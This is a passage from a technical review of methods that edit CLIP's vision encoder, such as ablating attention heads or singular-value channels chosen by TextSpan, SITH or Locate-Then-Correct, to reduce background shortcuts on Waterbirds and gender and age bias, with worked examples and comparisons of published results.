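| Waterbird on land | +0.9 | −1.4 | +0.1 | −0.4 (wrong) | +1.0 (right) | +0.4 (right) |
| Unclear landbird on land | +0.2 | −1.4 | +0.1 | −1.1 (right) | +0.3 (wrong) | −0.3 (right) |

Both edits correct the prediction for the waterbird. The landbird is harder, perhaps because a branch hides half of it, and the bird heads slightly favour the wrong class for this image. The unedited model classified it correctly only because of the background. Zero ablation removes the background's contribution, so the prediction becomes wrong. Mean ablation leaves a constant contribution of −0.6 towards "landbird", which is just enough to keep the prediction correct.

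That constant push can cause new errors. Suppose an unclear waterbird on water gets +0.2 from the background head for the water, +0.4 from the bird heads and +0.1 from everything else. The total is +0.7 before editing and +0.5 after zero ablation, both of which are right, but mean ablation gives −0.1, which is wrong.

The effect of mean ablation also depends on which images are averaged. With contributions of −1.4 on land and +0.2 on water, the average is −0.6 if the dataset has equal numbers of both. If three quarters of the images showed land, the average would be −1.0, and mean ablation would leave the waterbird on land at exactly 0.

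Removing a shortcut can therefore lower accuracy in the groups it used to help. Gandelsman and colleagues switched off location-related heads in three OpenCLIP models, and accuracy rose in both mismatched groups in all three. But accuracy on waterbirds on water fell from 86.1% to 80.5% in ViT-B/16, from 93.1% to 92.1% in ViT-L/14 and from 69.8% to 62.3% in the larger ViT-H/14. In that group, ViT-H/14 classified about 48 fewer test images correctly, compared with about 420 more across the two mismatched groups.

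In all three models, the gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds shrank for both classes, so these results reflect more than a shifted threshold. In ViT-H/14, the gap fell from 32.6 to 19.0 points for waterbirds and from 25.4 to 10.1 points for landbirds.

It is less clear how much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters in practice. Yeo and colleagues found no difference, which follows from the formulas if the ablated heads have average scores close to zero. Gentile and colleagues repeated the 2023 head-ablation experiment on ViT-L/14 with zero ablation and got a worst-group accuracy of 68.0%, compared with the 72.9% originally published, even though the unedited models differed by only 0.2 points.

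The type of ablation may not explain the whole difference, since the two experiments could differ in other ways. Gandelsman and colleagues also describe their edit inconsistently, as mean ablation in the main text and as zeroing in an appendix.

### Editing the finished sum or the running model

Gandelsman et al. and Yeo et al. run the model as usual and record each head's direct contribution. They then replace the contributions of the chosen heads and add everything up again. The other terms don't change, so the arithmetic in the worked example describes the edit completely. But the edit doesn't undo the influence a head has already had on later layers. Gandelsman et al. list these indirect effects as a limitation of their analysis.

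The alternative is to make the change during the forward pass, which is the computation that leads from the image to the embedding. Later layers then receive different tokens, so they may compute different attention weights and outputs. The total score changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{total}}=\Delta s_u+\sum_{k\ \text{after}\ u}\Delta s_k$$

For a direct edit, the second term is zero. In a propagated edit, it can have the opposite sign to the first term and partly cancel it. In the worked example, zero-ablating the background head raises the waterbird's score by 1.4. If a later head then contributed 1.1 more towards "landbird", the total would be −0.1, and CLIP would still give the wrong answer.

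The table below groups the methods. Its last row covers RoboShot and Ortho-Cali, which is similar to RoboShot but projects the text embeddings of the classes instead of the image embedding.

| | What the edit changes | Do later layers respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues | Direct contributions of heads | No |
| Yeo and colleagues | Direct contributions of heads | No |
| Gentile and colleagues | Singular values of heads in the last four layers | Yes |
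| Joseph and colleagues | SAE features inside the encoder | Yes |
| RoboShot and Ortho-Cali | Finished embeddings | No layers remain |

Researchers have studied this kind of compensation, or self-repair, mostly in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is missing, another compensates. This happens even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and would have been an obvious explanation.

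In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced a single attention head's output with its output on unrelated text. They then compared the change in the correct next word's score with the change in the head's direct contribution to that score. If the head's contribution falls by 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. They found this self-repair for many late heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so removing a useful head improved the prediction.

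Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from the normalisation at the end of the model. Removing a head tends to shorten the final vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. This effect should matter less for zero-shot CLIP, because the length of the embedding doesn't affect which class wins. The amplification would change only the balance between the embedding and a fixed offset, which many versions of CLIP add after normalising.

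There is also evidence of self-repair in CLIP. In their 2024 study of neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated all the neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 during the forward pass, and ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they instead removed only what those neurons contribute through later attention heads, with everything else held fixed, accuracy was 29.6%. The first edit blocks more routes to the output but lowered accuracy less, which they attribute to self-repair. An entire layer of neurons is much larger than a few background heads, so the result doesn't indicate how much of a shortcut would return after a typical edit.

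The position of the edit probably matters too. After the last layer's attention block, only one MLP block remains, while an edit in a middle layer leaves many more blocks that could compensate. But a middle-layer edit also keeps the cue from reaching those blocks, which can be an advantage, and Joseph and colleagues got their best results in the middle layers. A head's direct score predicts the effect of a direct edit exactly, but finding the effect of a propagated edit requires running the edited model.

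### Entanglement

All of these operations work best when the cue and the class occupy separate directions. If they overlap, removing one damages the other.

Let $w$ and $b$ be unit vectors that represent the bird's own features and the background, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Then $w$ is the sum of a part along $b$, with length 0.5, and a part perpendicular to $b$. Projecting out $b$ deletes the first part, which accounts for $0.5^2$, or a quarter, of the squared length of $w$.

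The effect on a score follows directly. Suppose an image embedding contains $\alpha$ units of bird evidence and $\beta$ units of background, so that it equals $\alpha w+\beta b$, and suppose the classifier measures its component along $w$. Before and after projection, the score is

$$\langle \alpha w+\beta b,\,w\rangle=\alpha+0.5\beta\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad 0.75\,\alpha$$

The background no longer affects the answer, but the bird evidence is a quarter weaker. A weaker signal for the wrong class elsewhere in the embedding is now enough to make the prediction wrong.

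The losses add up when one removes several directions. Removing ten perpendicular directions that each have a cosine of only 0.2 with $w$ would reduce the squared length of $w$ by 40%. A lower projection strength reduces the damage but leaves some of the cue. At $\lambda=0.5$, half of the component along $b$ remains, and $w$ still loses 19% of its squared length in the first example.

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) found that this is an obstacle on Waterbirds even with full knowledge of the spurious features. They knew the background of every training image and had masks marking the bird's pixels. They scored each coordinate of a model's final representation by how much it depended on the bird compared with the background, then trained a linear classifier on the highest-scoring coordinates.

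With ResNet-50, a convolutional network, keeping the best 100 coordinates raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. A classifier trained on images with balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%, so most of the possible improvement remained. With DINOv2, the only vision transformer of the three models tested, the same selection method made the results worse. Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that its individual coordinates mix the spurious feature with other information.

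Changing the coordinates worked much better. They used group labels to train a linear autoencoder that divides the representation into one part for the bird, one for the background and one for everything else. A classifier that used only the bird part reached 78.7% with ResNet-50, and 81.7% after a further reduction to 20 dimensions. A linear map can therefore largely separate bird information from background information in that model, but finding the map requires labels and training.

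None of the three models was CLIP, and all the accuracies come from classifiers trained on Waterbirds. Such a classifier can adapt to the features that remain after an edit. Zero-shot CLIP has to keep using the text embeddings of the class names, so the same amount of entanglement could do more harm.

Later work on CLIP is more encouraging. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that decomposes the 512-dimensional embeddings of ViT-B/32 into 50 concepts, uses text descriptions to identify the ones that represent backgrounds, and rebuilds the embeddings without them. Zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds improved by 22.6%, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank by 17.8%. If both figures are percentage points, average accuracy also rose, by 4.8 points. Some of the improvement may come from compressing the embeddings into 50 concepts,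 which also discards other information, so the fair comparison is with embeddings rebuilt from all 50 concepts.

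## Choosing attention heads, and directions inside them, by describing them in words

An edit requires a list of units to remove. An attention head's contribution is a vector in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so one can find the sentences that best match each head's contribution and remove the heads whose sentences describe backgrounds. This requires no background labels for the images, but someone has to name the unwanted cue in advance. It also assumes that a head's description predicts well what removing the head will do.

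### How TextSpan describes a head

Gandelsman and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 with TextSpan, an algorithm that describes one head at a time using a large set of images and a pool of candidate sentences. For the pool, they had ChatGPT write general descriptions of photographs and then more descriptions of certain kinds, such as colors, until they had 3,498 sentences.

Let $c_1,\ldots,c_K$ be the head's contributions to the embeddings of $K$ images, and let $\bar{c}$ be their average. A set of sentences $\mathcal{T}$ explains the part of the variation that lies in the subspace spanned by their text embeddings:

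$$V(\mathcal{T})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k-\bar{c})\right\rVert_2^2$$

No formula gives the best set of $m$ sentences directly, so TextSpan picks them one at a time.

1. It projects each text embedding onto the space that the head's contributions span. The result, $r_i$, is long if the head can express much of sentence $i$ and short if it can't.
2. For each sentence, it computes $\langle c_k,r_i\rangle$ for every image and takes the variance of these numbers. It picks the sentence $i^*$ with the largest variance.
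3. It removes the direction $r=r_{i^*}$ from all the contributions and all the sentences:

$$c_k\leftarrow c_k-\frac{\langle c_k,r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r,\qquad r_i\leftarrow r_i-\frac{\langle r_i,r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

4. It returns to step 2 until it has $m$ sentences.

An invented example shows why step 3 matters. Suppose a head's contributions vary along two perpendicular directions, with variance 4 along the first and 1 along the second. The sentence "a beach" has $r=(1,0)$, "an ocean" has $(0.9,0.1)$ and "a night scene" has $(0,1)$. Their variances are 4, 3.25 and 1, so TextSpan picks "a beach" first. Without step 3, it would pick "an ocean" next, although that adds almost nothing new. With step 3, "an ocean" becomes $(0,0.1)$, with a variance of 0.01, so TextSpan picks "a night scene" instead.

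For some heads in ViT-L/14, the top sentences share an obvious theme. The sentences for head 10 of layer 23 (the last layer, counting from 0) are about numbers of objects or people, and those for head 1 of layer 22 are about shapes. The sentences for head 11 of layer 21 name places, including Arizona, Cyprus and Seoul.

To test whether the sentences capture what matters, Gandelsman and colleagues projected each head's contribution onto its own 60 sentences and replaced everything else in the embedding with its average. ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model. This is limited evidence for the sentences, because a head in ViT-L/14 has only 64 channels. Its contributions vary in about 64 dimensions, so almost any 60 independent directions in that space would preserve most of the variation. ChatGPT's sentences also preserved more accuracy than common English words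 or random vectors with 10 to 60 directions per head, which is more informative.

### Why the last few layers are enough

Gandelsman and colleagues described only the heads in the last four layers, because the earlier attention layers and the MLP blocks have little direct effect on the embedding. When they averaged out the last four attention layers as well as the earlier ones, ImageNet accuracy fell drastically.

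Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, averaged out layers from the last one backwards. The accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16 quickly fell to zero. In vision transformers trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers had been averaged out. The ImageNet models seem to encode the same useful features in many layers, so a short list of late heads would describe them less completely than it describes CLIP.

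### Removing the location heads

For the Waterbirds experiment, Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions, marked the heads that were about geography or the kind of place an image shows, and replaced each marked head's contribution with its average. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result.

| Backbone | Worst group, unedited | Worst group, best random set | Worst group, location heads removed | Overall accuracy, before and after |
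|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 76.7%, 83.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 73.1%, 84.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 77.0%, 84.1% |

Keeping the best of five random sets makes the control harder to beat. On ViT-L/14, the best random set gained 10.0 points, and the location heads gained 15.2 points more than that. On ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14, the location heads beat the best random set by only 5.2 and 6.3 points.

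The low worst-group figure for ViT-H/14 understates how well the edit worked. After the edit, the model classified 87.9% of landbirds correctly on water and 98.0% on land, but only 62.3% of waterbirds on water and 43.3% on land. It predicted "landbird" too often on both backgrounds, which a different prompt might partly correct.

The edit worked less evenly on ViT-B/16. It removed the background gap for waterbirds, with 80.5% accuracy on water and 81.6% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was still lower on water than on land, though the gap shrank from 50.5 points to 36.8. The heads marked by hand therefore don't account for the whole shortcut in that model.

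### What a person has to decide

Marking heads is easy when all the sentences name places, but many heads in ViT-L/14 are less clear. The top sentences for head 5 of layer 23 mention tree branches, flowing water and a meadow, which could count as a location or as objects in nature. Those for head 4 of layer 22 mention dogs, toddlers, a waterfront and sports. Those for head 9 of layer 23 mention a cathedral, a reptile, a seagull and a clover, so removing that head might remove information about waterbirds as well as places.

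Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three reasons why a head may have no clear theme. It may not encode any single property, the pool may lack the right sentences, or several heads may encode a property only in combination. Yeo and colleagues criticise the method because it takes manual work and its descriptions are often inconclusive. They add that a description isn't enough to tell whether a head encodes the background itself or the link between background and bird. They explore this distinction by using the model's errors to select heads.

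Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, measured how common clear heads are. They labeled five heads by hand, gave these to ChatGPT as examples, and had it name the property shared by each remaining head's sentences. They then checked by hand whether at least three of a head's sentences fitted its label.

| Model | Training data | Share of heads that fit their label |
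|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 43.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 14.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 35.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 16.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 45.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 56.2% |

For the models trained on LAION-2B, these shares correspond to 36 of the 64 late heads in ViT-L/14 but only 8 of the 48 in ViT-B/16. Gandelsman and colleagues used models of the same two sizes, trained on the same data, and removing location heads worked much better in ViT-L/14. Two models are too few to establish that having more clearly described heads is the reason, but we would expect this result if a person can choose well only among such heads.

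Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no decision with a score, because they found no one-to-one match between heads and features. They define a feature by a few example phrases. For location, these are "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh". The text embeddings of the phrases span a subspace $B$. If $z$ is the whole image embedding and $c_i$ is the contribution of component $i$, which can be a head or an MLP block, its score for the feature is

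$$s_i=\text{corr}\left(\text{Proj}_B\,c_i,\ \text{Proj}_B\,z\right)$$

taken over a set of images. A high score means that the component's contribution rises and falls with the whole embedding in the part of the space that concerns location. To protect the class, they picked the ten components that scored high for location but not for birds.

Averaging out these ten components raised the worst-group accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 from 50.7% to 74.4%, and the average over groups from 72.7% to 79.0%. The worst-group gain of 23.7 points is about twice the 11.9 points that Gandelsman and colleagues got on a ViT-B/16 by reading the heads' descriptions. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because Balasubramanian and colleagues built a new version of Waterbirds that leaves out background photographs already containing birds. Those photographs can produce images with two birds of different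 classes, and editing the background heads can't make the labels of such images reliable. Still, the score worked well in a model where few heads have clear descriptions, which supports ranking components over sorting them into types.

### Ranking heads by gender and age

Text can also define a demographic attribute. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for heads through which gender or age influences CLIP's guesses about people's occupations. They studied a ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-2B, using 25,416 photographs covering 42 occupations. The photographs came from FACET, a fairness benchmark in which human annotators labeled each person's occupation, apparent gender and apparent age.

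Earlier researchers found a concept's direction inside a network by training a classifier on example images. Yasser and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder instead. They described each concept in five ways, such as "woman" and "feminine face" for female, and averaged the text embeddings. For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's contributions over all photographs of that occupation. The cosine similarity between this average and a concept's average text embedding measures how strongly the head aligns with the concept.

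Let $S_{\text{occ}}$ be a head's similarity to the occupation, and let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be its similarities to the two demographic concepts with the largest absolute values, in that order. The head becomes a candidate if, for at least one occupation,

$$|S_1|-|S_2|>\tau_{\text{gap}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad |S_{\text{occ}}|>\tau_{\text{occ}}$$

The first condition selects heads that align more with one demographic concept than with the others. The second excludes heads that barely align with the occupation. Neither condition requires a head to align more with gender than with the occupation, so a head that meets both may also carry useful information about the occupation.

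Yasser and colleagues chose the two thresholds by trying 2,400 combinations. For each one they averaged out the candidate heads, and they kept the combination that reduced bias the most without lowering accuracy. Their measure of bias is Cramér's $V$. For $N$ photographs of one occupation and two genders, it is

$$V=\sqrt{\chi^2/N}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the predictions for the two groups differ from what one would expect if gender made no difference. $V$ is 0 if CLIP's guesses have the same distribution for men and women, and 1 if the two groups never receive the same guess. They averaged it over the occupations with a statistically significant difference. There were 19 of these for gender and 7 for age.

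| | Accuracy | Bias ($V$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, unedited | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Gender, four chosen heads removed | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Gender, four random heads removed (mean of ten draws) | 64.16% | 0.381 |
| Age, unedited | 64.30% | 0.224 |
| Age, three chosen heads removed | 64.50% | 0.222 |
| Age, three random heads removed (mean of ten draws) | 63.87% | 0.226 |

The random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones. This control doesn't fully rule out an effect from choosing thresholds on the evaluation data, because the random heads weren't selected through such a search. But the fall in gender bias is more than nine times the standard deviation across the random draws (0.002), so a lucky choice of thresholds probably doesn't explain it.

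The effect on gender bias was much larger in some occupations than on average. CLIP mistook 78.2% of female doctors for nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. Removing the four heads reduced these shares to 55.3% and 36.7%, and raised the share of female doctors CLIP recognised as doctors from 13.4% to 29.6%. The same share for male doctors rose only from 37.2% to 38.3%, so the edit did more than make CLIP likelier to answer "doctor" for everyone.

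Head 4 of the last layer produced 87% of the reduction in bias for doctors and about 90% for craftsmen. As a separate check, Yasser and colleagues added demographic and occupational phrases to TextSpan's pool, and gender-related phrases were among the top descriptions for this head.

The edit raised accuracy on doctors by 7.6 points but lowered accuracy on nurses by 5.4 points. Among the 19 occupations with significant gender bias, 11 improved, 7 got worse and 1 stayed the same. Removing a head that pushes predictions one way can leave the model biased in another direction, so Yasser and colleagues present ablation as a way to diagnose bias rather than remedy it.

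The method had little effect on age bias. The largest gap was among guards, where CLIP recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones. Removing the three age heads left the figure for older guards unchanged and slightly increased $V$, from 0.238 to 0.247. Only 29 photographs showed older guards, so a small effect would be hard to detect. Removing the same heads affected gender bias more, lowering its $V$ by 0.015, mainly because they included head 4 of the last layer.

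Yasser and colleagues suggest that CLIP encodes age more diffusely than gender, but two other explanations are possible. There was less age bias than gender bias to reduce, and phrases such as "mature adult" may define a poorer direction than "man" or "woman" do.

An earlier result with TextSpan also suggests that removing whole heads only partly reduces gender bias. Yeo and colleagues used TextSpan descriptions to choose which heads to remove from ViT-L/14. On GenderBias-VL, the average accuracy gap between men and women fell from 12.9 to 10.2 points over all occupations, and from 54.7 to 42.7 points over the ten worst.

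### Describing directions inside a head

Head 4 of the last layer encodes more than gender. Gentile and colleagues examined the same head in a ViT-L/14 trained on the same data and found that its strongest output directions concern women, couples, spouses and groups of people. Removing the whole head discards all of these directions. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), describes each direction separately, so one can remove some and keep the rest.

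SITH starts from a head's weights, while TextSpan starts from the head's outputs on a set of images. SITH uses singular value decomposition to split the head's linear map, also called its value-output matrix, into 64 channels. It labels each channel by its output direction $w_j$, since the head writes that direction to the class token.

To compare $w_j$ with text, SITH passes it through CLIP's final normalisation and projection. Image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the shared space, so SITH also subtracts the average image embedding from $w_j$ and the average text embedding from each phrase, then rescales the results to length 1. Gentile and colleagues computed the average image embedding from CC12M, a collection of about 12 million web images, although they call SITH "data-free". SITH needs no images from the task and no record of how each head responds to images.

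Next, Gentile and colleagues look for a few phrases that add up to the direction, each with a non-negative weight. The phrases most similar to the direction wouldn't work as well, because they tend to repeat one another. The single best match also misses half of the meaning if, for example, a direction means "red apple" and the pool contains only "red" and "apple". Their algorithm, COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), works as follows.

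1. It starts with the whole direction as the residual, which is the part still to be explained, and picks the phrase most similar to it.
2. It finds the non-negative weights with which the phrases chosen so far best reproduce the direction, and subtracts their weighted sum from the direction to get a new residual.
3. It scores every remaining phrase and adds the one with the highest score.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has $K$ phrases, and fits the weights one last time.

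If $\gamma_i$ is the embedding of phrase $i$, $\rho$ is the current residual and $S$ is the set of phrases already chosen, the score is

$$\text{score}(i)=\langle \rho,\gamma_i\rangle+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\langle\gamma_i,\gamma_j\rangle$$

The first term, for reconstruction, favors phrases that explain what the phrases already chosen do not. The second, for coherence, favors phrases similar to those already chosen. With $\lambda=0$, COMP reduces to a standard method that uses only the first term.

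For an example with invented numbers, suppose COMP has chosen "ocean beach". "Brass fitting" has a similarity of 0.25 to the residual and 0.05 to "ocean beach", while "surf culture" has 0.20 and 0.50. The standard method would add "brass fitting". With $\lambda=0.3$, "brass fitting" scores 0.265 and "surf culture" scores 0.35, so COMP adds "surf culture".

Gentile and colleagues drew their phrases from ConceptNet, a database of 1.35 million concepts, and used $\lambda=0.3$ and five phrases per direction for the edit. TextSpan describes head 11 in layer 21 with a list of places from around the world. One channel of that head gets a much more specific label: "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california".

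They measured how closely each label's weighted phrases reproduced the direction, and used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, to assess how coherent the phrases were. Taking the most similar phrases gave coherent lists that reproduced the direction poorly. The standard method reproduced it well but often mixed unrelated phrases, and COMP gave the best balance of accuracy and coherence. Replacing every output direction in the last layer with its reconstruction hardly reduced zero-shot accuracy on any of four datasets. The reconstructions were less accurate in earlier layers, probably in part because the final projection suits the last layer's output best.

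The coherence term also makes editing riskier. A direction may combine beaches with something unrelated, but COMP is designed to prefer a second beach phrase over one for the unrelated concept. The label can then leave out that concept, even though removing the channel removes it too. A channel can also add $w_j$ or subtract it, depending on the image. A sum of phrases with non-negative weights describes only one of these cases, while switching off the channel removes both.

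### Removing the background directions

The last four layers of ViT-L/14 have 4,096 channels, too many for a person to read comfortably. Gentile and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini each channel's five phrases and their weights, and had it rate from 1 to 5 how clearly the phrases referred to the setting of an outdoor image. They switched off every channel rated 3 or higher by setting its singular value to zero.

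The wording of the request affects which channels the edit removes. The request gave "forest", "ocean", "beach" and "mountains" as examples of backgrounds, and Waterbirds uses forests, oceans and lakes. The method therefore uses knowledge of what the backgrounds look like, although it uses no background labels. The request also gave a list of indoor phrases as an example that should get a 1, so the edit should spare channels about rooms, even in heads that TextSpan would label as location heads. The cut-off at 3 is fairly inclusive. The example for that rating combined a mountain peak with a hiker and hiking boots, so the edit can remove channels that also encode objects.

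| ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random channels removed (mean of five runs) | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen with TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background channels removed with SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing the selected channels raised worst-group accuracy by 22.7 points, while removing random ones lowered it by 2.8, so the choice of channels clearly matters. The advantage over removing whole heads is only 2.6 points, and how much that means depends on how reliable the TextSpan figure is.

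### Three results for the same method

Three papers report results for TextSpan on ViT-L/14, and they differ by much more than 2.6 points.

| TextSpan on ViT-L/14 | Worst group, unedited | Worst group, edited | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues | 47.7% | 72.9% | 25.2 |
| Gentile and colleagues | 47.9% | 68.0% | 20.1 |
| Yeo and colleagues | 44.5% | 61.8% | 17.3 |

The two re-runs differ by 6.2 points, and 3.4 of those were there before any edit, most likely because the prompts differed. The other 2.8 points come from the edit itself. One plausible cause is that the re-runs used different lists of heads, since two people reading the same descriptions can mark different ones. The re-run by Yeo and colleagues is unlikely to be weak in general, because its gains on the other two backbones were slightly larger than the original paper's (12.6 points against 11.9 on ViT-B/16,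 and 8.4 against 6.1 on ViT-H/14).

Gentile and colleagues' unedited model performed almost identically to the original one, so something else must explain the gap between the two sets of edited results. The ablation method may be the reason. Gentile and colleagues used zero ablation, which would have shifted the threshold between the two classes if the original experiment used mean ablation.

The published numbers are compatible with such a shift. An accuracy of 68.0% matches 1,533 correct answers out of 2,255 landbirds on water, while no whole number of correct answers out of 642 waterbirds on land rounds to it. The worst group is therefore the same as in the original experiment, with about 110 fewer correct answers. Overall, the re-run has about 139 fewer. A threshold that favored "waterbird" more would misclassify more landbirds on both backgrounds and fewer waterbirds, which could produce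 these totals. The accuracies of all four groups would show whether this happened. A different list of heads could also have contributed, as could the edit's effect on later layers if Gentile and colleagues zeroed the heads inside the running model.

### How much the smaller unit adds

If SITH's worst group is also landbirds on water, its 2.6-point advantage there means about 59 more correct images. Its 0.9-point advantage in overall accuracy means about 52 more in the whole test set, so there would be little net change outside the worst group. Both edits were tested on the same photographs, so the difference probably isn't due to which images happened to be in the test set.

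It is much less certain that the smaller unit explains SITH's advantage. The original TextSpan result, 72.9%, is 2.3 points higher than SITH's, so SITH is ahead only of the re-run. The edits also differ in more than size, because a person chose the heads for TextSpan, whereas GPT-5-mini chose the channels for SITH using different descriptions. A cleaner test would compare removing a set of heads entirely with removing only the background channels in those same heads.

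In the other edits Gentile and colleagues tried, working with channels made a small difference. Strengthening the channels related to a task and weakening the others raised accuracy by 1.0 point on a flower dataset, 0.3 on aircraft and 0.8 on textures. So far, SITH's clearer practical advantage is that it automates the reading of descriptions and needs no images from the task.

TextSpan and SITH both choose units by their descriptions, without checking whether a unit affects the decision at hand. Using finer units doesn't fix this. A channel labeled "mountain road" may favor neither "waterbird" nor "landbird". Removing it would then barely help on Waterbirds, but it could make CLIP worse at tasks where mountain roads matter. On CounterAnimal, removing heads chosen with TextSpan lowered accuracy.

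## Choosing attention heads from the model's mistakes

Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), which Yeo and colleagues introduced in May 2025, chooses heads based on CLIP's wrong answers rather than on descriptions. On images with misleading backgrounds, it compares the heads that dominate when CLIP is wrong with those that dominate when it is right. It then ablates the first set and strengthens the second. A later version, *Locate then Correct*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The figures below come from the 2025 version.

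### From scores to a short list of heads

LTC selects heads using only the mismatched groups. It splits the images in these groups into those CLIP misclassified and those it classified correctly.

1. It scores each head on each image by how far the head's direct contribution $c_{l,h}$ favors the class CLIP predicted, $\hat{y}$, over the other class, $\bar{y}$. With more than two classes, $\bar{y}$ is the second most probable one.

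$$V_{l,h}=\langle c_{l,h},\ \hat{t}_{\hat{y}}-\hat{t}_{\bar{y}}\rangle$$

2. It keeps only the highest-scoring head for each image, which gets a 1, while every other head gets a 0.
3. It averages these values over the wrong images and over the right images. The results, $p^{\text{wrong}}_{l,h}$ and $p^{\text{right}}_{l,h}$, are the shares of images on which the head came top.
4. It labels a head a shortcut head if $p^{\text{wrong}}_{l,h}-p^{\text{right}}_{l,h}>\gamma$, and a class head if the reverse difference exceeds $\gamma$. The threshold is $\gamma=1/n$, where $n$ is the number of heads that came top on at least one image.

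In this example with invented numbers, four heads came top at least once, so $\gamma$ is 25%.

| | Top on wrong images | Top on right images | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 55% | 20% | +35 | Shortcut head |
| Head B | 20% | 60% | −40 | Class head |
| Head C | 15% | 12% | +3 | Left alone |
| Head D | 10% | 8% | +2 | Left alone |

The final lists are very short. In ViT-L/14, LTC selected one shortcut head and two class heads out of 384.

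### What the argument assumes

The reasoning behind the subtraction is simple. On a mismatched image, let $B$ be the class heads' total push towards the true class and $S$ the shortcut heads' total push away from it. The score for the true class is then

$$B-S+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small contribution from everything else. If CLIP is wrong, $S$ must have outweighed $B$, and if it is right, $B$ must have outweighed $S$. Shortcut heads should therefore account for a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, and class heads for a smaller share.

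This works only if the scores in step 1 measure how much each head pushes CLIP towards the predicted class. Yeo and colleagues first define them that way, but their derivation uses the true class. Suppose CLIP calls a waterbird on land a landbird. If heads were scored by the true class, a background head that favored "landbird" would get one of the lowest scores, so it would never rank first and LTC couldn't select it. The shortcut head that LTC found in ViT-B/16 has descriptions about lakes, farmland and ponds, which fits scoring by the predicted class.

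The argument also concerns total contributions, while LTC keeps only the top head for each image. If ten background heads each pushed a little towards the wrong class, different heads would rank first on different images, and each head's share of images could stay below the threshold. LTC is therefore better suited to a shortcut concentrated in a few heads than to one spread across many.

A more basic assumption is that the background causes the mistakes. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra et al., 2026) provides some indirect support. It studies UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, the background and an object that appears with the car. Of all pairs of training images from different classes, 18.1% shared at least one shortcut, compared with 94.8% of the 986 pairs that a frozen encoder placed closest together. Images that are easy to confuse therefore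 usually share a shortcut, at least in a dataset designed to contain strong ones. However, these figures describe similarities between images, not zero-shot mistakes.

Some mistakes will have other causes, such as a head responding wrongly to the bird's shape, and LTC would count that as evidence of a shortcut. A head may also push every image toward "waterbird". If most of CLIP's mistakes are landbirds on water, such a head will rank first more often on wrong images than on right ones, even if the background doesn't affect it. Mean ablation wouldn't help in that case, because it preserves the head's average contribution.

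Wrong labels could cause a similar problem. A species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists the eastern towhee, the western meadowlark and the western wood pewee as "water", although all three are landbirds. If Waterbirds uses the same labels, CLIP is marked wrong whenever it correctly calls a meadowlark in a forest a landbird, and LTC may attribute the error to the heads that recognised the bird.

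Some heads may both help and harm the model. Madasu, Lal and Howard report in *Pruning the Paradox* that CLIP's most informative heads improve its performance but also amplify bias.

Yeo and colleagues tested whether heads need to be selected from the mismatched groups by selecting them from the whole dataset instead. In ViT-L/14, this gave the same heads. In ViT-H/14, worst-group accuracy after the edit fell from 71.3% to 69.3%. In ViT-B/16, it fell from 73.3% to 15%, because LTC misclassified a shortcut head as a class head and strengthened it.

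### Removing one kind of head and strengthening the other

LTC replaces each shortcut head's contribution with its average over the dataset. In the class heads, it amplifies features that distinguish the classes, a step Yeo and colleagues call knowledge injection.

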